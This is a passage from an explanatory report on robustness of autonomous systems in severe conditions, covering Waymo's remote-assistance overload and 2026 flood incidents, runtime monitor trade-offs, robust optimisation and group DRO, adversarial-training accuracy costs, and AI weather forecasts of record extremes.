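| 10 agents | 600 | 60 minutes |
| 20 agents | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 50 agents | About 40 | About 1 minute |
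| 10 agents, but cars send a tenth as many requests | About 4 | About 1 minute |

The safety factor of 3 would be generous if cars needed help at unrelated times, but a power cut makes them all need it at once. Woods calls this saturation, meaning that current demands use up all of a system's capacity to respond.

Real queues can be worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, notes that poor handling of requests can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He also observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have to free the cars in a particular order.

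Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The invented company has one agent for every 80 cars. Nobody outside Waymo can tell whether 70 is enough, because that depends on how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often that happens.

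### What Waymo changed

Waymo's changes resemble the last row of the table. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a whole region as blacked out. Waymo's Chinmay Jain said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars with this information don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

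This is much cheaper than hiring five times as many agents, but it removes a safety check when junctions are most chaotic. It is hard to say how much protection the check gave, because agents also make mistakes. The Markey report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on wrong information from an agent. Waymo had reasonable grounds for trusting the cars more, since they had already made more than 7,000 crossings.

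But the change deals with power cuts, and fleets have since jammed for other reasons. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred Baidu robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Caixin Global (2026) attributes the safety stops to a suspected system failure and mentions minor collisions but no injuries. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco in traffic after a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, Waymo paused its service there after cars got stuck on flooded streets, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

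That record supports the resilience engineers. Fixing the causes of past surprises won't prepare a company for every new one, so it also needs a way to clear its cars off the road whatever the cause. Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley want emergency plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Wansley also wants regulators to require companies to take part in simulated emergencies.

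### When to stop and when to keep working

Whether a car should stop and wait for confirmation depends on how long the wait will be. Suppose, using invented figures, that crossing a dark junction without confirmation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, and that confirmation removes this risk. Suppose also that each minute spent standing in the junction has a 1 in a million chance of causing an injury, through a rear-end crash or a delayed ambulance. If an agent answers after one minute, waiting is a tenth as dangerous as crossing without confirmation. After ten minutes the risks are equal, and after an hour, the delay at the overloaded help desk, waiting is six times as dangerous.

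So a request for help needs a time limit, after which the car crosses carefully or finds somewhere better to wait. The limit should be shorter when many cars are stopping, because a fire engine can get round one stationary car more easily than round six. Woods describes a similar pattern, in which people in different roles each do what makes sense locally and the results add up to a failure. The same problem affects Simplex, because stopping may be a verified safe action for one car and still be unsafe when 800 cars do it. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) notes that when there are many controllers, engineers have to show that the interactions between them are safe, as well as each decision.

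Smith has argued for four years that the definition of the minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard. On Smith's reading, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't may not qualify as Level 4, the level at which nobody needs to take over. A minimum standard makes sense because it would permit a stop in a parking bay but forbid a company from counting a stop in the middle of a junction as a success.

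Other systems cannot safely stop immediately. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it lands, a ventilator has to keep a patient breathing, and reactor fuel needs cooling long after the chain reaction has ended. Their fallback has to keep providing a reduced service, and engineers have to design it for the severe conditions in which it will run.

A driverless car falls in between. It may stop, but first it has to get out of the way, so it must still be able to see, steer and brake for perhaps a few hundred metres without remote help. Kröger and Brettin discuss letting a damaged or restricted car "limp" to a better position, which requires far less of it than finishing the trip. That short drive is a good candidate for a fixed design basis. A regulator could test it by cutting off remote assistance to a whole simulated fleet in the dark and counting how many cars are still blocking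 a lane ten minutes later.

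## Whether a system can tell that conditions have become too hard

Parking a car before a storm and stopping it safely during one both depend on detecting the storm in time. The runtime monitor does much of this detection. In the Simplex example, the monitor measured the clear road ahead without error and switched controllers at exactly the right distance. Real monitors miss some dangers and also raise alarms in conditions the car could have handled.

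### What a monitor can check

A monitor can look for trouble in several places:

- It can compare external conditions with the limits of the ODD, using a satellite position, a thermometer or a weather service's flood warnings.
- It can check the quality of the sensor signal, because mud on a lens or electrical noise can ruin a picture on a clear day.
- It can measure how far a new input is from the training data, for example by checking whether an image is much darker than any the model learned from.
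- It can estimate how uncertain the model is, from the model's own confidence score, from its internal values, or from contradictions between one moment and the next. In the Tempe crash, for example, the repeated reclassifying of the pedestrian could have set off an alarm.

These checks measure different things. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. Distance from the training data is therefore only a rough guide to whether the model is wrong. Confidence scores are a more direct guide, but neural networks often give high scores to wrong answers. The National Academies committee wants developers to calibrate the scores, so that answers given with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Engineers can confirm the calibration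 only with data that resemble the conditions the system will meet.

The committee also explains why a monitor can have the same faults as the system it checks. Its example is a car designed to drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but the car needs computer vision to measure the light and look for fog or rain. If the vision program makes mistakes, so will any monitor that relies on it. The driving system and the monitor may also fail at the same moment, since water on a lens can hide both a pedestrian and the edge of a flood.

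Detecting something entirely new is harder still. A network learns only the features that its training task requires. If every road in the training pictures was either dry or slightly wet, the network may have learned nothing that varies with the depth of water. A flooded road would then produce nearly the same internal values as a wet one, and a monitor that compares those values would detect nothing unusual. Developers can add pictures of floods, but the same problem remains for whatever they didn't think of. They can also test a monitor on unusual examples that they kept out of training, but the result is valid only if future surprises resemble those examples, and the committee found that nobody can check this before deployment.

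A monitor doesn't have to use machine learning, and its job is often easier than that of the system it supervises. For example, recognising that an image is foggy is easier than finding a pedestrian in it. How much this helps has to be tested by experiment.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a program that finds the runway in pictures taken from an aircraft about to land. They trained the program, a small detector, on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. They counted an answer as correct only if the detector's box closely matched the true outline of the runway. By that standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the pictures.

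They then added three monitors. The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the limits for a normal approach. The image monitor measured brightness, colour saturation, the amount of detail and the number of edges, and rejected any image with a value that was extreme compared with the training set. The model monitor checked the detector's internal values and rejected answers when those values fell outside the ranges recorded for correct answers in training.

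The table gives the results per 1,000 pictures. The last column, calculated from the others, is the error rate among the pictures that the monitors let through.

| Monitor | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
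| Model | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Out of every 1,000 pictures, the monitors together rejected 408 and caught 97 wrong answers, nearly half of the total. Rejecting 408 pictures at random would have caught about 82, so the pictures that got through were only slightly more reliable than the full set. The model monitor caught the most errors relative to the number of pictures it rejected, about twice as many as random rejection would have.

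The domain monitor is meant to enforce the limits, so it has to reject a picture taken from outside them even if the detector is right. It checked only the aircraft's position and angle. The written ODD also called for clear daylight without fog or rain, but the monitor couldn't enforce this because the data held no information about weather.

In a second experiment, the researchers added fog, blur, noise or excess brightness to the same pictures. In the thickest fog the detector was wrong on 293 pictures in 1,000, and the image monitor caught 281 of those errors. It also rejected 666 of the 707 correct answers, which left the system with almost no answers to give. The researchers consider this acceptable in rare conditions.

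The image monitor was much worse at flagging a moderate blur like that of frosted glass. The detector's errors nearly doubled, to 386 per 1,000, but the monitor rejected 194 pictures, about as many as when the pictures were clean. Apparently the blur changed brightness and the monitor's other simple measurements too little to trigger more rejections.

Heavy noise raised the detector's errors to 816 per 1,000, and the model monitor caught only 47 of them. Dario and colleagues explain that a monitor tied to the model's internal workings is sensitive to whatever disturbs the model. This is the inherited error that the National Academies committee describes. The image monitor doesn't depend on the detector, and it rejected every noisy picture.

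These monitors were deliberately simple and attached to one small detector, so better ones surely exist. An aircraft also takes many pictures during an approach, and one bad answer need not cause a bad landing. Still, the results give reason to doubt any safety argument that assumes a monitor will always detect when conditions are too hard for the model. The researchers concluded that monitoring reduced availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

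### The price of a sensitive alarm

Most monitors have a threshold that engineers can adjust. The National Academies committee describes the difficulty as choosing a setting that detects essentially every departure from the permitted conditions with an acceptable rate of false alarms. Suppose a taxi could drive for 1,000 hours, of which 20 are dangerous, and compare two settings. (The numbers are invented.)

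| | Catches 95% of dangerous hours, false alarms in 5% of safe hours | Catches 99.5% of dangerous hours, false alarms in 15% of safe hours |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous hours missed | 1 | 0.1 |
| Safe hours wasted | 49 | 147 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 28% | 12% |

The stricter setting avoids another 0.9 dangerous hours but wastes another 98 safe ones. If the taxi fails once per thousand dangerous hours and once per million safe ones, as in the original worked example, the stricter setting prevents about one failure for every million hours of possible driving. But if people drive those 98 safe hours instead and fail more than about once per 100,000 hours, the stricter setting leads to more failures than it prevents. A designer working to an accepted level of risk would make this calculation before choosing a threshold. Requiring the most sensitive monitor available, without this calculation,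 could make the roads more dangerous.

Together, the three landing monitors caught 48% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones, which was far worse than either invented setting.

False alarms matter more as the danger gets rarer. If only one hour in a million is dangerous, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of safe hours will park the taxi for about 50,000 safe hours to catch the dangerous one. So parking a vehicle to avoid such a rare danger makes sense only if the danger is easy to tell apart from safe conditions. A citywide power cut may be easy enough to identify, since the utility company can confirm it, but an unusual pattern of reflections on a wet road probably isn't.

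Engineers can reduce false alarms by having a monitor act only after several alarms in a row, but this helps less when the errors aren't independent. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so one false alarm per thousand checks would mean 36 an hour. If the monitor acted only after three alarms in a row, and the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one in 28,000 hours. The wait would add a fifth of a second, in which a car at 16 metres per second travels 3.2 metres. But pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause three in a row. The monitor may therefore have to wait much longer for an independent check.

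### The floods of 2026

In 2026, Waymo monitored forecasts, official alerts and live weather for signs of flooding, and its cars could detect water on the road.

On 20 April an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed but drove on. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Nobody was hurt. Electrek's *Waymo recalls 3791 robotaxis* (2026) reports two such incidents in the city within two weeks.

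Waymo restricted its cars the same day, and on 24 April its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. According to the filing, on faster roads the cars tended to slow but not stop for a lane that might be impassable. Waymo left that behaviour to be fixed later. In the interim, it narrowed the conditions in which the cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that might flood.

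In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo doesn't appear to have published such a description since.

The interim restrictions had been in place for a month when more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour of 20 May. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that an empty Waymo car entered a flooded road and stood there for about an hour. Waymo said roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, the company's other internal triggers hadn't taken effect either.

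Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that only one car needed recovery that afternoon but that the flooding had temporarily held up "a handful" of others (*Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). Rachael Knudsen, a reporter riding in one, told a local television station that it got past one pool of water, then slowed less than expected for a second pool and hit it (Washington Times, 2026).

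Waymo then extended its suspension from San Antonio, which had been without service since late April, to Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* also lists Nashville. Atlanta's service returned after about a week.

The next serious test was a storm in San Francisco on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in a registry of AI incidents, reports Waymo's statement that it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet. Waymo didn't pause the service until about 11 am. Barmann's (2026) *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* describes how, by then, one car had stopped in front of water spouting from manholes, blocking one of the few lanes that other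 drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere in the city had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over at least ten times, and could no longer reach customer support.

Five days later the company acted sooner, agreeing to pause service before heavy rain and unusually high tides arrived, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the pause began at 4 am on 23 November with no end date.

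### What went wrong, and for whom it matters

The San Antonio car sensed the hazard but slowed down when it should have stopped. Slowing down is often a good response to uncertainty. The National Academies committee recommends it when a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, because moving closer may give the cameras a better view. But a closer view of muddy water doesn't show how deep it is, so the car needed a rule for when to stop.

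This kind of failure most weakens the case for planning to recover, because a fallback is useless if the software doesn't choose it after detecting a hazard. It is also the easiest kind to find in advance. A regulator with a fixed list of severe conditions could have put water across a 40 mph lane, in simulation or on a test track, and checked whether the car stopped. Supporters of a design basis can reasonably cite San Antonio as evidence, provided the list would have included flooded fast roads.

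In San Francisco, the car on Oak Street did stop, but in a bad place. Other drivers were getting through, so the stop may have been a false alarm. But at about the same time, firefighters were rescuing two people whose cars had got stuck in floodwater in another part of the city. Anyone who scores a flood monitor has to judge whether a car that stopped would have made it across, and what happened to the drivers who tried is an unreliable guide.

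In Atlanta, the problem was mainly that the warning came too late, which weakens the case for restricting where a system may operate. Suppose that heavy rain floods the low roads 20 minutes after it starts, and that a fleet needs 40 minutes to finish its trips and park. If the company waits for an official warning that comes 30 minutes into the storm, some cars may be driving among flooded roads for 50 minutes. To have them all parked before the roads flood, it must call them in 20 minutes before the rain begins. It then has to rely on forecasts, some of which will be wrong, so acting earlier means more false alarms.

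A late warning should do less harm to a system with a good fallback, because a car that recognises water can stop at the edge even if it has received no weather alert. The Atlanta car drove into the water, and Waymo's explanation covers the missing alert but not whether the car failed to detect the water or detected it and kept going. Either way, the interim remedy had only changed when and where the cars drove, so when the restriction failed, they still had the defect that had led to the recall.

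Failing to sense a hazard at all is worse for both approaches, because the car neither leaves the area nor switches to its fallback. Knudsen's account of the second pool may describe such a failure, though a car that detected the water and misjudged it would have behaved the same way. The frosted-glass blur in the landing study is a clearer example. Missed hazards also weaken a risk calculation, because the analyst needs to know how often the monitor misses them, and the committee found that estimates of that rate rest on assumptions nobody can test before deployment. They weaken the case for a fixed design basis least where a design can withstand a condition without recognising it. A dam's spillway works whether or not anyone has noticed the flood, but a car has to detect water before it can stop for it.

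A fleet that pauses before every forecast storm relies less on what each car can sense, but the whole city loses service. Bryant Walker Smith told TTNews that a pause was right in the short term but couldn't be the long-term answer, because "the world also needs to function in inclement weather". Smith also thinks Waymo needs more data from such conditions, probably from cars with a human supervising or driving. If the cars stay in their depot whenever heavy rain is forecast, they collect very little of the data the system needs to learn to recognise a flood.

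## What robustness in severe conditions costs in ordinary ones

A taxi company that parks its fleet before every storm gains safety but provides less service. Making the cars able to drive through storms would have other drawbacks, perhaps the expense of extra sensors or a vision program that does slightly worse in sunshine. The size of these drawbacks depends largely on how many things have to go wrong together before the design fails.

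### Planning for some delays but not all of them

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim studied how much performance a plan loses in ordinary conditions when it is designed to withstand severe ones. In robust optimisation, planners look for a plan that works for every combination of inputs in a stated set. If that set includes the worst value of every input at once, the plan is safe but performs worse in ordinary conditions. Bertsimas and Sim let the planner choose a number, Γ (gamma), and guarded against at most Γ of the n uncertain quantities reaching their worst values together.

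Suppose a road crew has 100 jobs to do one after another. Each usually takes 10 minutes but may overrun by up to 5. A plan that allows for every job overrunning needs 1,500 minutes. A plan that allows for any 30 jobs overrunning (Γ = 30) needs 1,000 + 30 × 5 = 1,150 minutes.

More than 30 jobs may overrun, but others will probably finish early. If the delays are independent, and each job is as likely to finish a given amount early as the same amount late, the chance of exceeding the plan is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). For Γ = 30, this bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%.

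| Γ | Minutes reserved | Chance of running over is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,050 | 61% |
| 20 | 1,100 | 14% |
| 30 | 1,150 | 1.1% |
| 40 | 1,200 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1,500 | 0 |

The last 300 minutes of protection remove a risk of at most 1 in 3,000. The formula can also overstate the risk. If a coin toss decided whether each job ran 5 minutes early or late, the chance of exceeding 1,150 minutes would be only about 1 in 1,100.

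A small margin can protect the schedule here because early finishes offset late ones, and they do so more reliably when there are more jobs. To keep the limit at 1.1%, Γ has to be three times the square root of n. With 10,000 jobs, Γ is 300 and the margin adds 1.5% to the schedule, compared with 15% for 100 jobs. With nine jobs, Γ is nine, so the margin has to be large enough for every job to run late.

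A single storm can invalidate the bound by delaying every job. If each job overruns by 5 minutes, the work takes 1,500 minutes, 350 more than the plan allows. Even 2 extra minutes per job would exceed the 150 spare minutes. If a storm delays every job by 5 minutes in one schedule out of 20, the plan fails at least 5% of the time, even if the formula gives a lower figure.

This matters for driverless cars because fog affects every camera in a fleet at once, just as the San Francisco power cut made hundreds of Waymo's cars need help at the same time. A developer can protect against faults that occur at unrelated times, such as worn-out sensors, with little loss of ordinary performance. Protection against fog should be calculated with Γ closer to n, which assumes that nearly all the uncertain quantities take their worst values together.

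### Training for something between the average and the worst

Developers of machine learning can also choose how much pessimism to build in. Where ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training data, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) starts from a set of possible mixes of conditions. For each candidate model it finds the mix that gives the highest average loss, and it then picks the model for which that highest loss is lowest. In symbols, with θ for the model and Q for a mix in the set:

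minimise over θ the maximum over Q of (average loss of θ under Q)

If the set holds only the training mix, this is ordinary training. If the set is very wide, Sagawa and colleagues warn, training may be too pessimistic because it optimises the model for mixes that would never occur. They used a narrower version called group DRO, in which the developer names the groups in advance, such as clear weather, rain and fog. The worst mix consists entirely of the group with the highest loss, so group DRO minimises the loss in that group.

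Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst share of cases, say the worst 10%. When the share is 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as the share shrinks, it approaches the worst-case loss. The table compares two invented pedestrian detectors on average loss, CVaR, and worst-case loss.

| | Share of pictures | Detector A misses | Detector B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 80% | 1% | 2% |
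| Rain | 15% | 4% | 4% |
| Fog | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Average | | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | | 12% | 7% |
| Worst group | | 20% | 10% |

For detector A, the worst tenth of the pictures is all of the fog and a third of the rain, so its CVaR is halfway between its miss rates of 20% in fog and 4% in rain. Detector A does better on average, and detector B does better on the other two measures. B's average accuracy is only 0.3 percentage points lower, but it misses twice as many pedestrians in clear weather. Out of 1,000 pictures, B has five fewer misses than A in fog and eight more in clear weather.

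A developer can also calculate CVaR over individual pictures, without grouping them by weather. Nobody then has to label the weather, but the hardest tenth may contain many mislabeled pictures, for which a correct prediction is counted as an error.

### What worst-group training cost

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group during training and raises the weights of groups with high loss, so the model adjusts more to the groups it handles badly. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, training this way took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

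At first it often made little difference, because a network that fits every training picture has almost no loss left to trade between groups. In a test on celebrity photographs, where the program had to identify hair colour and blond men were rare, accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with either kind of training. Group DRO worked much better once the researchers stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly. These were the best results from 2019:

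| Task | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A one-point change in a small group affects far fewer pictures than a one-point change in the average. In 1,000 bird pictures with the same proportions as the training data, about 12 show a water bird on land. If that was the worst group, group DRO got about three more of those pictures right and misclassified about 38 more of the others.

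The trade would be worthwhile if a mistake on a rare picture did more than about 12 times as much harm as a mistake on a common one. It would also be worthwhile if rare pictures grew from 1% of the total to more than about 12%, because the robust model would then have better average accuracy. So a developer who expects conditions to change may want the robust model even if they care only about the average.

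Simply showing the network every group equally often did nearly as well on the birds, with 95.1% accuracy on average and 88.0% in the worst group. On the sentences, it did worse than ordinary training on both measures.

Last-layer retraining, a later method, involves a smaller trade-off. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then replaces its final layer with a new one trained on pictures held back from the first stage. This can work because the ordinary network has usually learned to recognise both the bird and the background, but its last layer relies too much on the background. In 2023 Tyler LaBonte and colleagues found that retraining helped even when the held-back data seemed as unbalanced as the rest, and called this a free lunch. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced the gain mainly to a better balance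 between groups in the second stage. When the balance was the same as in the first stage, retraining didn't improve on ordinary training.

Somebody still has to find rare examples, or a good substitute for them. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and several rivals with little data and very few minority-group examples, which is closer to what a hospital or carmaker may have. Many of the methods need group labels, and automatic labelling worked poorly when the groups were very uneven. There were also too few rare examples to choose a method's settings reliably. With five test pictures in the worst group, for example, one lucky answer raises the measured accuracy for that group by 20 points.

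The most consistent method in that study alters copies of training pictures in ways that would change the model's answer, and uses them to teach the model which features matter. Delzer and Bender also note that earlier independent comparisons gave mixed results, with ordinary training sometimes matching the specialised methods. The 2019 figures therefore best indicate how much performance in ordinary conditions a developer may lose when the groups are known and well labelled.

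### Whether resisting attacks must cost accuracy

Researchers have argued longest about the drawbacks of a much stricter kind of robustness, resistance to adversarial attacks. An adversarial attack makes a tiny change to a picture, often invisible to a person, that causes a network to give a wrong answer. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for the most damaging changes within a fixed limit and trains the network on the altered pictures. Networks trained this way usually do worse on unaltered pictures.

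Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss is unavoidable for one kind of artificial data. Each example belongs to one of two classes and has one strong clue, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues. Each weak clue is barely better than a guess, but together they are right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can't change the strong clue much, but can shift every weak clue slightly so that together they point to the wrong class.

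Their theorem follows from counting. In 1,000 examples, the strong clue is wrong in 50. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most ten mistakes, so it gets at least 40 of those 50 right by following the weak clues instead of the strong one. Suppose the attacker now reverses the weak clues in the other 950. Each of these looks exactly like an example with a misleading strong clue, so the classifier again follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time, which is now a mistake. Its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

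More data can't help in that setting, because the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy is in the data itself. Results on real images are more mixed. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially for handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many.

In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues turned the trade-off into a setting that developers can adjust. Their method, TRADES, adds two terms during training, as *SORA* (2026) sets out:

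ordinary loss + β × (largest change in the model's output that an allowed attack can cause)

A higher β buys more stability at the expense of ordinary accuracy. The usual value for small photographs is 6.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang and colleagues disputed that this trade-off is inherent. They measured how far apart pictures of different classes are in standard datasets and found the distances much larger than the changes an attacker is allowed to make. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist for those pictures, and they attributed the trade-off seen in practice to training methods that fail to find it. This is a good answer to the theorem, which assumes an attacker who can make one class look like another. But it doesn't tell a developer how to train the better classifier, and Tsipras and colleagues had already acknowledged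 that networks might rely on fragile clues even where a perfect classifier exists.

Recent results partly support both sides. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust networks lost 3.5 points of ordinary accuracy in the easiest of four tests and 17.5 in the hardest, which had 100 kinds of object and few pictures of each. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they lost 8.5 points. About half of the comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

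On two of the four tests, though, the best robust network beat its ordinary counterpart by 0.4 points. The gap has also been narrowing. The robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, and those from 2024 averaged 77.4%. The newest network in the comparison dates from 2024, so the gap may be smaller now.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from the training method. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) reports a different loss function that beat TRADES in every test, both under attack and on unaltered pictures, so TRADES can't have been at the limit. With 100 kinds of object, the gains were 1.1 points under attack and 2.5 on unaltered pictures. Extra unlabelled pictures also help with both, according to *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026). Even so, the view that the conflict is built in remains common.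 *FrameShield* (2025), on detecting unusual events in video, calls the conflict "intrinsic to robust optimization in general".

How much performance a network loses in ordinary conditions also depends on how strong an attack it has to resist. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) gives results for one network trained against attacks of several strengths. The attacker could change the brightness of each colour in each pixel by up to a set number of steps out of 255.

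| Largest change allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| 1 step | 89.0% |
| 2 steps | 82.6% |
| 4 steps | 69.4% |
| 8 steps | 48.3% |

The reference accuracy for this design with ordinary training is 96.0%, so the network was about two points less accurate on unaltered pictures. When the researchers doubled the weight on unaltered pictures, accuracy on them rose by 0.4 points, but accuracy under the strongest attack fell by 1.6 points. In a smaller network, the same change improved both.

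Yang's side better explains where most of the lost accuracy comes from, at least for photographs, but a developer who needs a network this year will probably still have to accept some loss. These figures are for changes chosen to do the most damage at each pixel. Fog doesn't alter pictures that way, so the figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a network would lose by being made robust to weather. Bunzel similarly notes that results may differ for naturally degraded pictures.

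### Weather forecasts on record-breaking days

Weather forecasting offers a test under real severe conditions. AI models that learn from past weather now often forecast better than models that calculate the weather from the laws of physics. But Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that physics-based models do better when the weather breaks a record. Their paper, *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, appeared in its final version in April 2026 as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*.

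The researchers divided the world's land, excluding Antarctica, into 244,450 cells. For each cell and calendar month, they found the most extreme heat, cold and wind between 1979 and 2017, the years on which most of the AI models were trained. In 2020, these records were broken in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Heat records occurred in only about one in 1,100 combinations of place and time, so forecasts of them hardly affected a model's average score.

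Over the whole year, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi, but not Pangu-Weather, predicted temperature better than HRES, the leading European physics-based forecast, at most lead times. All three predicted wind better. For record-breaking weather, HRES beat all three at almost every lead time, as it also did in 2018. The AI forecasts were too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. It was as if their predictions were loosely capped near the highest value in their training data. The AI models also tended to fail on the same events, so a forecaster couldn't rely on comparing them to catch errors.

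*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) reports the opposite result for a newer kind of AI model. It argues that the earlier comparison, which looked like a clear case of better average performance at the expense of the extremes, wasn't like for like.

A single forecast can represent the average of the possible outcomes or just one of them. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 34 °C and a 20% chance of reaching 40 °C, and the record is 38 °C. Developers trained the older AI models to minimise the average squared error, and the best forecast by that measure is the mean, 35.2 °C. A model that forecasts the mean never predicts a record on such days, although one in five sets one. HRES forecasts one physically possible course of the weather, so it may land on either 34 or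 40. If it picked between them at random with the right odds, its average squared error would be twice that of the mean, but it would predict some of the records.

Wessel and colleagues instead compared sets of forecasts. The European weather centre runs its physics model 50 times from slightly different starting points. Two newer AI models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, also produce dozens of possible outcomes. In three-day forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, WeatherNext2's overall score was 25% better than the physics model's, and its score for predicting whether a heat record would occur was 24% better. WeatherGen's scores were 17% and 21% better, respectively.

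Between 39% and 45% of heat records, depending on the forecast range, were hotter than all 50 physics forecasts. For the AI models, the share was between 9% and 21%. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature exceeded all 50 physics forecasts made 12 hours earlier, while the AI models gave substantial probability to temperatures close to the actual one. A standard statistical correction reduced the share of records the physics model missed to between 9% and 16%, but the AI models still did better on the broader scores.

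These results cover only heat in a single year, so they don't show whether the finding on record cold and wind holds for the newer models. The ranking also depends on which data are used as the true temperature. Measured against one widely used reconstruction of past weather, the AI models had no consistent lead. Measured against 5,778 weather stations, they led again, but by less, and even they completely missed about half of the record temperatures at those stations.

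Zhang and colleagues had expected the newer models to have similar trouble forecasting records, because they learn from the same history. But for heat in 2022, the newer models did no worse than the physics model. A city still shouldn't rely on a single forecast from one of the older AI models to warn of a record. However, this weakness doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of learning from data. Much of it came from training a model to give one average answer, and models trained to predict the whole range of outcomes did better on ordinary days too.

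### Three ways to pay

Robustness can cost money, ordinary accuracy or service, and a developer often has some choice about which.

The simplest cost is money. TRADES typically takes ten steps to search for a damaging change before each adjustment of the network, so training needs many times more computing. The developer pays for that once, however many cars use the result. If better training costs an extra 10 million dollars, that is 2,500 dollars per car in a fleet of 4,000 and 100 dollars per car in a fleet of 100,000. Extra training is therefore cheap for a large fleet, provided that it solves the problem. Extra hardware has to be bought for every car, so a 1,000-dollar radar adds 1,000 dollars per car whatever the size of the fleet.

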